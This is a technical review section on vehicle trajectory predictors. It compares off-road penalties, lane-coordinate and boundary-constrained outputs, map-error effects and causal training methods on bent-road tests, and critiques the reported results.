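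## Can predictions be forced to stay on the road?

Engineers can reduce off-road predictions without knowing which input causes them. One approach adds a penalty during training for every predicted point that is off the road, but the network can still predict off-road paths on unfamiliar roads. Another builds the lanes into the output, which makes off-road paths nearly impossible on any road, as long as the map is right.

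### Penalties during training

Standard training corrects only the predicted path closest to the recorded one. Rahimi and Alahi designed three extra losses that apply to all six paths. They add them to the ordinary loss with a weight $\alpha$, which they set as high as they could while keeping the displacement error close to its original value:

$$L = L_{\text{original}} + \alpha L_{\text{extra}}$$

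The off-road loss uses a signed distance $d$, which is the distance from a point to the edge of the drivable area, positive outside and negative inside. With $K$ paths, $T$ time steps and a safety margin $\epsilon$, it is

$$L_{\text{off-road}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\bigl(d(z_t^k)+\epsilon,\;0\bigr).$$

If the margin is 0.5 metres, a point 2 metres beyond the kerb adds 2.5 to the sum for its path, a point 0.2 metres inside the kerb adds 0.3, and a point 1 metre inside adds nothing. The penalty grows steadily with distance, so its gradient always pulls an off-road point towards the nearest part of the road.

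*DRIFT* (2026) describes a planner for the car's own path that instead gives every point outside the road the same fixed penalty. A constant penalty has no gradient, so the part of the loss that compares the path with a human driver's has to pull the path back to the road. *DRIFT* describes its road term as a regulariser, not a safety guarantee.

The direction loss penalises driving against the traffic. It compares each predicted point, with heading $\gamma_t^k$, to every centreline point $c$, with heading $\theta_c$, and uses the best match:

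$$L_{\text{direction}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sum_{t}\min_{c}\Bigl[\max(\lVert z_t^k-c\rVert-\epsilon_d,0)+\max(|\gamma_t^k-\theta_c|-\epsilon_\theta,0)\Bigr]$$

A path down the oncoming lane lies close to that lane's centreline but points the wrong way, so the loss penalises it. At a junction, where many centrelines cross, a path can match one that is slightly further away but better aligned. An earlier loss that used only the nearest centreline had to leave out junctions.

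The diversity loss rewards paths that differ from one another. It adds up the average distance between each pair of paths, counting only paths that stay on the road:

$$\text{Diversity}=\sum_{\substack{i<j\\ i,j\text{ on road}}}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\lVert z_t^i-z_t^j\rVert$$

The restriction stops the network from raising its score by spreading paths across the pavement. Including this term from the start made training unstable, so Rahimi and Alahi added it only for a final ten passes through the data.

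On ordinary Argoverse 2 scenes, Wayformer's average displacement error stayed at 0.87 metres with either the off-road loss or the direction loss. The direction loss also halved the off-road score, from 0.68 to 0.34, since a path that runs along a lane is usually on the road. Using all three losses raised the error slightly, to 0.89 metres.

### How much do penalties help on bent roads?

Rahimi and Alahi then tested the predictors on roads bent by the scene attack. Their off-road score is the off-road loss itself, so it is a distance in metres, not a percentage.

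| Predictor | Argoverse 2, original roads | Argoverse 2, bent roads | nuScenes, original roads | nuScenes, bent roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 0.68 | 4.16 | 2.73 | 8.89 |
| Wayformer, off-road loss | 0.28 | 1.69 | 1.58 | 7.41 |
| Wayformer, all three losses | 0.44 | 3.53 | 1.67 | 6.93 |
| Autobots | 0.30 | 1.19 | 1.93 | 4.69 |
| Autobots, off-road loss | 0.21 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 3.34 |
| Autobots, all three losses | 0.19 | 0.80 | 1.01 | 3.09 |

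Rahimi and Alahi report an average reduction of 37% on bent roads, but this matches their table only if one picks the better of the two new versions in each case. The average reduction is 30% with the off-road loss alone and 26% with all three losses together. For Wayformer on Argoverse 2, the three losses together did much worse than the off-road loss alone, perhaps because the network had only those last ten passes to learn from the penalties.

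The penalties lower the score on both ordinary and bent roads but don't make the predictors less sensitive to the bend. On Argoverse 2, bending the road multiplies Wayformer's score by about six with or without the off-road loss. In the other three comparisons, the multiple is larger with the off-road loss. Even the best Wayformer result on bent roads, 1.69, is 2.5 times the score of the unmodified predictor on ordinary roads.

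The linear model from the earlier worked example suggests why. When lane and traffic agree, any two weights that add up to one produce a path that follows the lane exactly. The off-road loss is then zero for all these models, including the one that only copies traffic, so it does not make training favor the map. Real predictors benefit more from the loss than the linear model would, because some of their six paths do leave the road in training.

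Adding an off-road penalty to training removed between 15 and 59% of the off-road distance on bent roads. If off-road predictions happened mainly because standard training lacks this penalty, adding it should have removed most of that distance. The missing penalty therefore seems to be only part of the cause, although a heavier weight on it might remove more of the distance and make predictions somewhat less accurate.

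### Filtering out unreachable goals

Some predictors choose a vehicle's goal before working out its path, and the map can limit the choice of goals. *LAMP* (Han, Jung and colleagues, 2026) modifies MTR, which normally starts from 64 fixed goal points that do not depend on the road. The modified version starts from 64 typical vehicle paths learned from the recordings. A selector network keeps the 16 that best fit the scene, and the rest of the predictor refines them into the final output.

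To train the selector, Han and colleagues find every lane the vehicle could reach and measure the distance $d_k$ from the end of each typical path to the nearest of these lanes. The selector learns to give path $k$ a probability proportional to $e^{-d_k}$, so a path that ends 3 metres from the nearest reachable lane gets about 5% as much probability as one that ends on a reachable lane.

On Argoverse 2, 94.2% of the final paths stayed in the drivable area, compared with 92.5% for MTR. On a stricter measure that also checks traffic rules, such as whether the lanes connect, the share rose from 66.5% to 77.4%, but the final error for the best of six paths also rose, from 1.67 to 1.79 metres.

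Nearly 6% of the paths still left the drivable area. The selector uses only a path's endpoint, and the refinement step can then move it. Forecast-MAE, which has no such filter, kept 93.7% of its paths in the drivable area with a final error of 1.49 metres, so Han and colleagues' predictor has only a small advantage over other ordinary predictors. They did not test it on bent roads.

### Predicting along a lane

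*Stay on Track* changes the coordinates instead of the loss. It uses Frenet coordinates, which describe a position by its distance along a lane's centreline and its offset to the side. If a car follows the centreline for 30 metres around a left-hand bend with a radius of 60 metres, it ends about 7.5 metres to the left of its original direction. In Frenet coordinates, it has moved 30 metres along and 0 metres to the side, as it would on a straight road.

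The method is a wrapper around an existing predictor, whose architecture stays the same. It works as follows:

1. Find the closest lane whose direction is within 45 degrees of the target vehicle's heading.
2. Extend its centreline to 110 metres, with a separate copy for each branch at a fork.
3. For each centreline, convert the map and all the vehicles' tracks into coordinates along it.
4. Run the predictor to get six paths per centreline.
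5. Convert the paths back and keep the six most probable ones that end at least 1 metre apart.

During training, the wrapper uses only the centreline closest to the path the vehicle actually took. The predictor therefore learns mostly from examples in which the vehicle stays near an offset of zero.

The table gives the off-road probability, which is the total probability of all off-road paths. The last column gives the final error, in metres, of the best path on the original scenes. The bottom row shows results for an unlearned rule that applies several fixed accelerations along each lane.

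| Predictor | Original scenes | Single turn | Double turn | Ripple road | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 0.7% | 38.2% | 63.9% | 61.2% | 1.08 |
| LaneGCN in wrapper | 1.1% | 3.1% | 3.5% | 2.9% | 1.23 |
| MultiPath++ | 1.7% | 65.5% | 67.1% | 72.9% | 1.40 |
| MultiPath++ in wrapper | 1.2% | 3.6% | 3.7% | 3.5% | 1.47 |
| Fixed accelerations along lanes | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 3.75 |

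The wrapper removes more than 90% of the off-road probability on bent roads, far more than the penalties do. The fixed rule does even better, so the improvement seems to come from the coordinates rather than from anything the network has learned about roads. The network still makes predictions more accurate, since the rule's final error is about three times as large.

The change of coordinates makes it safe to extend the target's past motion. A car that has been driving straight along its lane has an offset near zero, and extending this offset makes the predicted path follow the bend. A predictor that relies on past motion and doesn't use the map would therefore pass the test. The wrapper prevents the failure, but it doesn't show whether the network now makes more use of the road layout.

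Staying on the road also doesn't make the predictions accurate. On bent roads, the most probable path with the wrapper still ended more than 2 metres from the expected endpoint in 70 to 88% of scenes, compared with 94 to 98% without it. Some of these misses may come from predicting the wrong speed, and the expected endpoint is artificial because it comes from bending the recorded path along with the road.

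Part of the lost accuracy on ordinary scenes comes from choosing the wrong lane. Giving the wrapper the correct centreline reduced LaneGCN's final error from 1.23 to 1.17 metres, recovering a little over a third of the loss, and recovered all of the loss for MultiPath++. The wrapper can also miss a lane. If the target has just passed a fork, the search may find only one of the two branches. Most of the remaining off-road predictions come from cases like this.

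### Mixing the edges of the road

Abouelazm and colleagues impose a stricter limit. Their predictor, built on HPTR, first searches the map for every direction the target could legally take. It treats the lanes as a graph, finds those within reach and groups them by direction. For each group, it traces the leftmost and rightmost routes through the graph. The outer edges of these routes become the left and right boundaries, each with a point every metre for up to 150 metres.

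The network does not output positions directly. For each pair of boundary points, left $\ell_i$ and right $r_i$, it outputs a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and the path goes through

$$p_i = w_i\,\ell_i + (1-w_i)\,r_i.$$

Take the left bend from before, where the lane's centre has moved 7.5 metres sideways by the time the vehicle is 30 metres ahead. If the lane is 4 metres wide, its left edge there is at about 9.5 metres and its right edge at 5.5. With a weight of 0.4 on the left edge, the path passes through

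$$0.4\times 9.5 + 0.6\times 5.5 = 7.1 \text{ metres},$$

slightly to the right of the centre. No weight can produce a position of 0, which is where a path straight ahead would be. Whatever the network has learned about traffic or history, it can only move the path between 5.5 and 9.5 metres.

The mix gives a path but not a speed, so the network also predicts an acceleration for each time step, limited to 8 m/s² in either direction. A car that starts at 10 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s² covers 25.5 metres of the path in three seconds.

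A steering rule called pure pursuit then turns the path and speed into motion. It steers the car towards a point on the path $L = 10$ metres ahead. If that point is $x$ metres to the side, the car turns with curvature $2x/L^2$. On the 60-metre bend, $x$ is about 0.83 metres, so the curvature is 1/60, the same as the bend's. A cap on curvature rules out turns that are too tight for a car.

Abouelazm and colleagues compared this predictor with standard HPTR on Argoverse 2, using 100 scenes for the scene attack:

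| Measure | HPTR | With boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Hard off-road rate, original scenes | 1.5% | 0.17% |
| Hard off-road rate, bent roads | 66% | 1% |
| Soft off-road rate, bent roads | 26% | 0.3% |
| Average error, best of six paths | 0.88 m | 0.95 m |
| Final error, best of six paths | 1.71 m | 1.82 m |
| Final error, single path | 5.60 m | 5.51 m |
| Miss rate | 26% | 30% |

The remaining off-road points come from small errors in smoothing the boundaries. Best-of-six errors are 6 to 8% higher, a modest loss of accuracy, but the final error for a single path is slightly lower.

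The boundaries may not be responsible for this increase in error. A version of HPTR with limits on acceleration and steering but no boundaries had a final error of 2.01 metres, worse than either predictor in the table. The recorded tracks are noisy, and 29% of them contain motion that breaks the limits, so a predictor restricted to those limits can't match them exactly. Abouelazm and colleagues did not test that version on bent roads. Motion limits alone would probably help little there, since a car can easily drive straight off a bend without breaking them.

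The predictor also had a lower error on left U-turns, which were absent from its training data. Its final error for the best of six paths was 3.84 metres, compared with 20.19 metres for HPTR. Both predictors still had a miss rate of 100% on these turns.

The off-road rates measure only whether the vehicle's centre leaves the road. In the 4-metre lane, a weight of 0.95 on the left edge puts the centre 20 centimetres from the kerb, so the prediction counts as on-road even though nearly half the car would be over the kerb. *FeaXDrive* (2026) identifies the same problem in planners and instead checks points across the vehicle's whole outline, which matters most in turns and on narrow roads.

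### Can traffic still mislead a constrained predictor?

A constrained predictor can still predict the wrong lane. Suppose the target's lane bends left at a fork while its neighbours go straight. The boundary-guided predictor generates paths for both branches, and a final part of the network assigns each path a probability. This part receives information about the surrounding vehicles, so if it has learned to match their direction, it will give the straight path a higher probability. The prediction then stays on the road but ends about 7.5 metres from the correct lane.

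In the lane-coordinate wrapper, traffic probably has less influence on this choice. The network that scores the centrelines takes only their shapes and the target's past motion as input. The conversion also subtracts the lane's shape from every track, so the predictor gains little by inferring that shape from other cars. But drivers often cut a corner in the same way, so the predictor can still learn to copy other cars' offsets from the centreline.

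Choosing goals near the lanes doesn't solve the problem either. *GC-GAT* (2025) describes a predictor that first chooses goals on the lane graph, and lists goals on the wrong lane as one of the predictor's two main weaknesses.

Forcing predictions to stay on the road may even make reliance on surrounding traffic harder to detect. Planning software could discard a predicted path across the pavement as obviously doubtful, but a path along the wrong branch looks normal. For constrained predictors, researchers would need to measure how often the most probable path takes the correct branch, and whether that share falls when neighbouring vehicles take the other one.

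### Vehicles that really leave the road

Drivers sometimes leave the mapped lanes. *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (Demmler, Hartung et al., 2025) shows three examples from the Waymo data: a car that turns into an unmarked car park, one that makes an illegal U-turn, and one that cuts across several lanes into oncoming traffic. A predictor that can only mix legal boundaries can't represent any of these paths, so the planning software would receive a confident prediction that the car will stay in its lane.

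Demmler and colleagues tested how this affects accuracy by replacing MTR's 64 fixed goal points with points on the lanes that the vehicle could legally reach within eight seconds. They also tried a mixture that gave the map-based points three times the weight of the fixed ones. For vehicles, the final error after eight seconds was 2.63 metres with fixed points, 2.57 with map-based points and 2.55 with the mixture. After three seconds, the map-based points did worst, probably because a vehicle's current motion matters more than the road over such a short time.

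The results depended on how closely the driver followed the map. When the true endpoint was within 1 metre of a legal route, both new versions beat the fixed points by about 20 centimetres. Beyond 1.5 metres, the map-based version did worse than the original, and the gap grew with distance. The mixture kept its advantage up to about 3 metres.

These goals guide the network without confining it, so a hard constraint would presumably do worse on the unusual cases. Demmler and colleagues suggest leaving illegal manoeuvres to a separate module, because falsely predicting one could make a self-driving car brake or swerve for no reason. That module would have to recognise the manoeuvre early enough to override the constrained prediction.

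### When the map is wrong

A constraint keeps the prediction on the mapped road, which may differ from the real road. Even with the carefully prepared maps of Argoverse 2, the boundary search failed in 0.28% of scenes because lanes were missing or the drivable area had gaps. Demmler and colleagues found no suitable lane for about 3% of the vehicles in their Waymo test, such as those in car parks far from the road, and used the fixed goals for them instead.

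The problem is larger for cars that draw their own map from sensors as they drive. Gogoi, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Matters*, tested a predictor called HiVT on nuScenes with several such maps. These are its errors for the best of six paths:

| Map given to the predictor | Final error | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn by MapTR | 0.84 m | 9.8% |
| Drawn by MapTRv2 with centrelines | 0.78 m | 8.5% |
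| The same, with uncertainty | 0.66 m | 5.6% |
| True map | 0.65 m | 5.4% |

In the third row, the mapping network also estimates how far each line might be from its true position. Earlier methods estimated this error separately for each point on a line, but if one point of a kerb is half a metre too far left, the points next to it probably are too. Gogoi and colleagues model these shared errors, which lets the predictor give less weight to lines that may be shifted or wrongly curved. Some of the gain may come from training the mapping network for longer.

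HiVT can depart from the map and use the motion of the target and its neighbours to make up for map errors, but a predictor confined to the mapped lanes cannot. Gogoi and colleagues give the example of a mapping network that draws a sharp turn because of sensor noise, and a predictor that then predicts with high confidence that the car will follow it. A boundary constraint would force every predicted path for that lane around the false turn, even if all the other cars were driving straight on. The study reports displacement errors for HiVT, not off-road rates, so its results probably understate the harm to a constrained predictor.

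*Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction* (2025) found that using map uncertainty improves predictions mainly when a vehicle's motion changes abruptly, such as when it goes from a straight road into a curve. It can make predictions worse during steady driving on a straight road, where past motion is the better guide. The benefit is therefore greatest when a vehicle is approaching a bend, which is the situation the scene attack imitates.

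A constraint can also allow for map errors by using a wider safety margin at the road edge. *GuidedWAM* (2026) does this for planners, with a penalty that steers the car's path back towards the road as the planner generates it. With the true map, the penalty begins when a corner of the car comes within 0.5 metres of the edge. With an edge detected by a network, it begins at 1 to 1.5 metres. On a road 8 metres wide, a 1.5-metre margin leaves a 2.14-metre-wide car 2.9 metres of sideways room without a penalty, compared with 4.9 metres for the 0.5-metre margin.

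## Can training remove the spurious correlation?

Output constraints keep a predicted path on the road but don't change which inputs the network relies on. Other researchers try to change this in training, so that the network uses the causes of a vehicle's motion and ignores inputs that are only correlated with it.

Driving recordings have no labels showing which relations are causal. Most of these methods therefore look for relations that hold in every place, assuming that only causal ones do. A car has to slow down for a tight bend in any city, but heavy traffic may go with tight right turns at only one junction. Training should keep the first relation and suppress the second.

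A proxy cue is harder to catch this way, because copying the cars ahead works in nearly every city.

### Comparing recording sites

Ordinary training pools the recordings from all sites and minimises the average error. A predictor can then rely on a cue that misleads it at some sites, as long as the cue helps on average. In *Towards Robust and Adaptive Motion Forecasting*, Liu and colleagues keep the sites separate and minimise

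$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\Bigl[R^e+\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_g R^e\rVert^2\Bigr].$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of sites, $R^e$ is the average error at site $e$, and $g$ is the last part of the network, which turns internal features into a path. The gradient $\nabla_g R^e$ is large when a small adjustment to $g$ would noticeably lower the error at that site. The penalty, with weight $\lambda$, therefore favours features for which the same $g$ is best at every site.

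This was tested on pedestrians, without a map. The spurious cue was an added input that imitated measurement noise but grew with how sharply the person's velocity was about to change. It was multiplied by 1, 2, 4 or 8 at the four training sites and by up to 64 at the test site. At 64, the average error of the ordinary predictor reached 3.0 metres, about three times its error within the training range. The penalised predictor's error rose much less.

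The penalty also lowered the average error at an unseen site from 0.54 to 0.46 metres on the original recordings, which had no artificial cue.

But the penalty can also remove useful information. In simulated crowds where people kept a larger distance from each other than in training, the error was 0.19 metres with or without the penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that it tends to discard local habits, which differ between places but still affect how people move. For vehicles, one such habit is driving on the left or right. In the simulated crowds, adding a separate part of the network for local style lowered the error to 0.11 metres.

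The linear model from the earlier worked example shows why the penalty may not remove a proxy cue. When the model's weights on lane and neighbours add up to one, the error and its gradient are both zero at every site. The penalty is therefore zero even for a model that only copies traffic, and adding more sites of the same kind does not change this.

The penalty could help if the sites differed in how well traffic matches the lane. Suppose that at most sites the neighbours' tracks fit the target's path slightly better than the centreline does, but one site has many exits where the neighbours leave the target's lane. Ordinary training may keep some weight on traffic because traffic improves predictions on average. The penalty would discourage this because the best weight on traffic differs between sites.

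### Altering the suspected features

*CaDeT* (Pourkeshavarz, Zhang and Rasouli, 2024) presents a method that doesn't need separate sites. The network divides each scene's features into a causal part and a spurious part, alters the spurious part during training, and penalises any resulting variation in the error.

The division uses attention, which scores how well each nearby lane piece or vehicle matches the target. If $s$ is the list of these scores, the causal part weights the elements by $\text{softmax}(s)$ and the spurious part by $\text{softmax}(-s)$, so an element with a high weight in one part gets a low weight in the other.

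To alter the spurious part, the method changes the mean and spread of its features to randomly drawn values. The draws vary about as much as these statistics vary between scenes in the same training batch, which keeps the altered features realistic. The objective is

$$L+\lambda\,\text{Var}_i(L_i),$$

where $L$ is the error of a prediction made from the causal part alone and $L_i$ is the error when the network also receives the spurious part with alteration $i$. After training, the predictor uses only the causal part.

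On the Waymo data, deleting the road users that human labellers considered irrelevant raised or lowered the error by an average of 8% per scene, compared with 20% for MTR. On Argoverse 2, the division into two parts on its own lowered the average error only from 0.93 to 0.88 metres, and adding the alterations lowered it to 0.71.

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues also trained on three Argoverse 2 cities and tested on the other three. These are the average errors in metres, for the best of six paths:

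| Predictor | Trained and tested on all six cities | Tested on three unseen cities |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast-MAE | 0.837 | 0.897 |
| CaDeT | 0.713 | 0.638 |

Surprisingly, CaDeT did better in new cities than in cities it had seen. Easier scenes might explain this, but Forecast-MAE did worse in the new cities. The comparison favours CaDeT, though it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from its training method.

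Pourkeshavarz and colleagues illustrate the intended division with an overtaking scene in which the road's constraints and the passing vehicle are causal and an oncoming vehicle is spurious. But the objective doesn't enforce this division. If a leading car's track predicts the target's path well, the network can place it in the causal part, which the alterations don't change, and the network would then still use this proxy cue after training.

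A predictor that copies the track of the car directly ahead can still score well on the deletion test, because labellers usually mark that car as relevant and the test leaves it in the scene.

### Choosing which vehicles may influence the target

CRiTIC, the predictor in *Curb Your Attention*, makes the choice of vehicles explicit. It adds a network to MTR that estimates, for each pair of vehicles, whether one influences the other. The estimates form a matrix $A$ with values between 0 and 1, and this matrix acts as a gate on the attention between vehicles:

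$$(\Phi\odot A)\,V+\alpha\,\bigl(\Phi\odot(1-A)\bigr)\,N$$

$\Phi$ contains the ordinary attention weights, $V$ contains the information from each vehicle, $N$ is random noise, and $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. During training, noise replaces the information from any vehicle whose gate is closed. At inference, $\alpha$ is zero and a threshold makes each gate fully open or fully closed.

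The training objective adds two terms to the prediction losses. The first penalises a graph with too many links, which limits the flow of information much as the information bottleneck does. The second rewards the network for reconstructing hidden parts of the vehicles' recorded motion from the linked vehicles.

On the Waymo data, deleting irrelevant road users changed CRiTIC's error by 9.9%, compared with 21.5% for MTR. But on complete scenes, CRiTIC's error was higher, at 0.389 metres against 0.339 for MTR. Keeping 20% of the possible links instead of 4% reduced CRiTIC's error to 0.362 metres, but deleting irrelevant road users then changed it by 16.0%. As *Curb Your Attention* points out, a predictor that ignored all other vehicles would pass the deletion test perfectly, so the result means little unless we also know how much the predictor uses traffic.

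The reported improvement of "up to 29%" at new sites also needs some care. It refers to the gap between errors at new sites and at training sites in the INTERACTION dataset:

| Predictor | Average error, training sites | Average error, new sites | Gap | Final error, new sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.14 m | 0.42 m | 0.28 m | 1.07 m |
| CRiTIC | 0.19 m | 0.39 m | 0.20 m | 1.07 m |

The gap in error between new sites and training sites shrank by 8 centimetres, but 5 of those centimetres came from larger errors at the training sites. The average error at new sites fell by only 7%, and the final error there didn't change.

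CRiTIC could also classify a leading car as a cause of the following car's motion. The method builds on Granger causality, a definition from time series analysis. Under this definition, one vehicle causes another's motion if the first vehicle's past helps predict the second's future better than the second's own past does alone. A car that has just driven round the next bend meets this definition even if the driver behind never looks at it. Taking the map into account could remove the apparent influence, and CRiTIC includes a summary of the nearby map in each vehicle's features. But *Curb Your Attention* leaves common causes and links between vehicles and road elements to future work.

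### Separating map and vehicle features

The planner in *CausalVAD* directly addresses the relation between map and traffic. It modifies VAD, a network that turns camera images into a grid of features representing the scene from above. VAD then extracts separate sets of features for lanes and vehicles from this grid, and uses both to predict other vehicles' motion and plan the car's own path.

Tang and colleagues argue that the shared grid confounds the lane and vehicle features. If a camera view of a straight road with steady traffic influences both, the lane features can contain information about the traffic, and the vehicle features can contain information about the lanes.

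Their remedy is to subtract from each set the part that typical features of the other set can account for. It works as follows:

1. Run a trained copy of VAD on all the training scenes and collect its features for objects, map elements and vehicle motion.
2. Group each kind into clusters and store the cluster centres, or prototypes: 10 for objects, 3 for map elements and 6 for vehicle motion.
3. Train a new network from scratch, with the prototypes fixed.
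4. Before the planning step, use attention to express each vehicle feature as far as possible as a mixture of map prototypes, and each map feature as a mixture of motion prototypes.
5. Subtract this mixture from the feature.

With $s$ for a feature and $c$ for its mixture of prototypes, the last step is

$$s_{\text{clean}}=s-G\odot c,$$

where $G$ is a learned gate that controls how much to subtract. The network makes similar corrections when it classifies objects and predicts the other vehicles' motion. The loss is the same as VAD's.

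In one scene, a bus cuts in from the next lane. In the original network, the vehicle features mostly reflect the straight lane, where cars nearly always go straight. After the subtraction, the bus's sideways movement stands out more, and the planner slows down.

The table compares the modified planner with VAD-tiny, the small version of VAD that it builds on. All errors are averages over three seconds on nuScenes.

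| Measure | VAD-tiny | CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|
| Error, all scenes | 0.74 m | 0.54 m |
| Collision rate | 0.44% | 0.11% |
| Error, driving straight | 0.75 m | 0.55 m |
| Error, turning | 1.07 m | 0.69 m |
| Error, strong noise in vehicle features | 0.98 m | 0.63 m |
| Error, strong noise in map features | 2.35 m | 0.86 m |
| Error, own speed set to zero | 6.94 m | 4.80 m |

The planner improved most in turns, which are rare in nuScenes. Its predictions for other vehicles also improved, and their final error fell from 1.20 to 0.96 metres. The gains were smaller when Tang and colleagues added their method to a stronger planner, SparseDrive, whose error fell from 0.58 to 0.53 metres.

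The noise tests are less clear evidence that the modified planner now relies on the right causes. Setting the input for the vehicle's own speed to zero raised each planner's error to about nine times its normal value, so the modified planner seems to depend on that input nearly as much as before. Noise in the map features raised VAD-tiny's error far more than noise in the vehicle features did, which suggests that VAD-tiny already relied more on the map than on other vehicles. The modified planner is much less sensitive to map noise, which could mean either that it filters out the noise or that it uses the map less.

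If lane layout and traffic carry the same information, the method could also subtract it from the map features instead of the vehicle features, leaving the planner to get it from the traffic. The gate determines which happens, and the unchanged loss doesn't favor keeping the information in the map features. The method also has only three map prototypes, one for each class of map element in nuScenes, so it probably can't represent many different road shapes.

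Tang and colleagues call their method a tractable approximation of backdoor adjustment, which corrects for a common cause, and say that it doesn't prove which effects are causal. The method assumes that the spurious part of a feature is added to the causal part. Some of the confounding also comes from outside the network, because real roads shape traffic. Giving the planner separate, perfect inputs for lanes and vehicles would remove the shared grid, but lane layout and traffic would still be correlated.

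### Should a predictor use the map less or more?

In *OOD Generalization of Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, He, Wan and colleagues (2026) classify map features as varying between places and train predictors to depend on them less. This seems to contradict the work on off-road predictions, where researchers usually complain that predictors make too little use of the map.

Their method, CMVTP, divides what it infers from past motion into two groups of hidden variables. Driving style and interaction between road users belong to the group that should stay the same everywhere. Road geometry and traffic layout belong to the group that changes from site to site. An additional decoder predicts the path from the stable features, and the original predictor learns to imitate it:

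$$L=(1-\varpi)\,\ell(Y_o,Y)+\varpi\,\ell(Y_o,Y_i)+\varsigma\,\ell(h_o,h_i)$$

Here $Y$ is the recorded path, $Y_o$ and $Y_i$ are the paths from the original and additional decoders, $h_o$ and $h_i$ are those decoders' internal features, and $\ell$ measures the difference between two quantities. The values of $\varpi$ and $\varsigma$ are 0.3 and 0.02, so the main goal is still to match the recorded path.

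He and colleagues added this training to six predictors and report error reductions of up to 12.75%, but the largest reduction at an unseen site in their tables of average and final errors is 9.5%, for the average error at a German roundabout. The average error typically fell by about 4% across unseen INTERACTION sites, and it fell by 1 to 5% on NGSIM, a separate set of US motorway recordings. The predictors were still much less accurate at unseen sites than at their training sites. The one with the 9.5% reduction had an average error of 3.32 metres at the German roundabout, compared with 0.83 to 1.40 metres at its training sites.

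All six predictors take only past motion as input, without a map, so the "map features" must be site-specific patterns that the network has learned from the tracks. For example, a predictor trained at one roundabout might learn that a car slowing to 25 km/h is about to curve right with a radius of 20 metres. At another junction, a car slowing to that speed may be about to stop or turn left.

A predictor can rely less on this memorised pattern while relying more on a map. The lane layout $S$ differs between places, but drivers respond to it in mostly the same way, so $P(S)$ changes from site to site while $P(z \mid h, S, a)$ is much more stable. A predictor that has learned to keep its predictions between the road edges on its map can apply the same rule at both junctions. He and colleagues discourage predictors from memorising particular layouts, and researchers working on off-road predictions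 want them to learn the general rule.

The two aims would conflict if someone applied the classification to a predictor that uses a map and suppressed every map feature that varies between sites. Lane curvature, for example, varies between sites, but a predictor needs it to follow an unfamiliar bend. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues avoid this conflict in principle by classifying the road's constraints as causal.

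*A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* takes an intermediate position, treating road topology (how roads connect) and general traffic rules as shared between cities, and lane widths and road alignment (the course a road takes) as local. But a predictor needs the alignment to keep its predicted trajectories on the road.

The method doesn't actually identify alignment and remove it. It designates half of the network's internal map features as shared, replaces the other half with random noise, and trains the network to predict the same path with and without the noise:

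$$L=L_{\text{pred}}(Y)+L_{\text{pred}}(\tilde Y)+\lambda\,\lVert Y-\tilde Y\rVert^2$$

Here $Y$ is the prediction with all the map features, $\tilde Y$ is the prediction with half of them replaced, and $L_{\text{pred}}$ compares each with the recorded path. The network can still encode the road's alignment in the half that isn't replaced. A simple model of how vehicles steer and accelerate then helps generate the path.

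After training on nuPlan recordings from Pittsburgh, the predictor had an average error of 0.90 metres on nuScenes, compared with 1.04 for Wayformer, the next best. When it was trained on Waymo and tested on nuPlan, its advantage was only 3%. In a separate comparison on nuScenes, the error was 0.85 metres with half of the map features kept, 1.12 with a fifth and 1.01 with four fifths. These tests compared settings on the dataset that was meant to be unseen, so the result for the best setting may somewhat understate the error on new data.

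Wang and colleagues treat the map as a common cause of all the vehicles' motion. They generate several versions of its features and average the predictions over them. Averaging over roads is the right way to estimate the typical effect of traffic, but a trajectory prediction must be specific to the road the vehicle is on. If the generated versions differed much from the actual map, averaging could make the predicted path follow a bend less closely. On nuScenes, their method's average error for the best of five paths was 1.17 metres, close to LAformer's 1.19.

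### Off-road predictions on changed roads

The table summarises the tests of predictors in new places. The reference predictors and datasets differ, so the percentages don't rank the methods.

| Method | Receives a map | Compared with | Change in average error in new places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance penalty (Liu and colleagues) | No | Same predictor, ordinary training | −15% |
| CaDeT (Pourkeshavarz and colleagues) | Yes | Forecast-MAE | −29% |
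| CRiTIC (*Curb Your Attention*) | Yes | MTR | −7% |
| CMVTP (He and colleagues) | No | Same predictors, ordinary training | About −4% |
| Physics-guided causal model | Yes | Wayformer | −13% and −3% |

None of these five studies tests its model on lanes that have been bent or reports an off-road rate. The physics-guided study comes closest, with a figure showing its predicted path staying on the road in one left turn. *CausalVAD*'s score on the NAVSIM benchmark, which penalises leaving the road, rose from 80.5 to 87.2, but Tang and colleagues report only the total score, not the off-road component.

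The lower displacement errors don't show that the predictor has learned to use the map, because a predictor that stops using traffic may rely on the target's own history instead. Suppose the linear model receives lane curvature, the neighbours' curvature and the curvature of the target's recent path, and all three agree in training. Gradient descent from zero gives each a weight of one third. If training then blocks the traffic input, the other two each get a weight of one half.

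Consider the bend from before, where the lane moves 7.5 metres sideways over 30 metres and the target has been driving straight. The sideways errors are:

| Situation | All three inputs | Traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours go straight at a fork | 5 m | 3.75 m |
| Neighbours follow the bend, as in the scene attack | 2.5 m | 3.75 m |

Removing the reliance on traffic helps at the fork but makes the prediction worse in the scene attack, where traffic was a useful guide. A method could therefore remove this spurious correlation and still increase the off-road rate on bent roads.

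In the linear model, choosing the right training scenes could solve the problem. The bent roads that Bahari and colleagues used for fine-tuning discourage reliance on history but not on traffic, because the neighbours' tracks bend too. If the neighbours were removed from some of these scenes, the map alone would show the bend there, and the model could reach zero error only by putting all its weight on the lane. A real network could still learn to use the map on empty roads and copy other cars when they are present, so the training would also need scenes with forks where the neighbours leave the target's lane.
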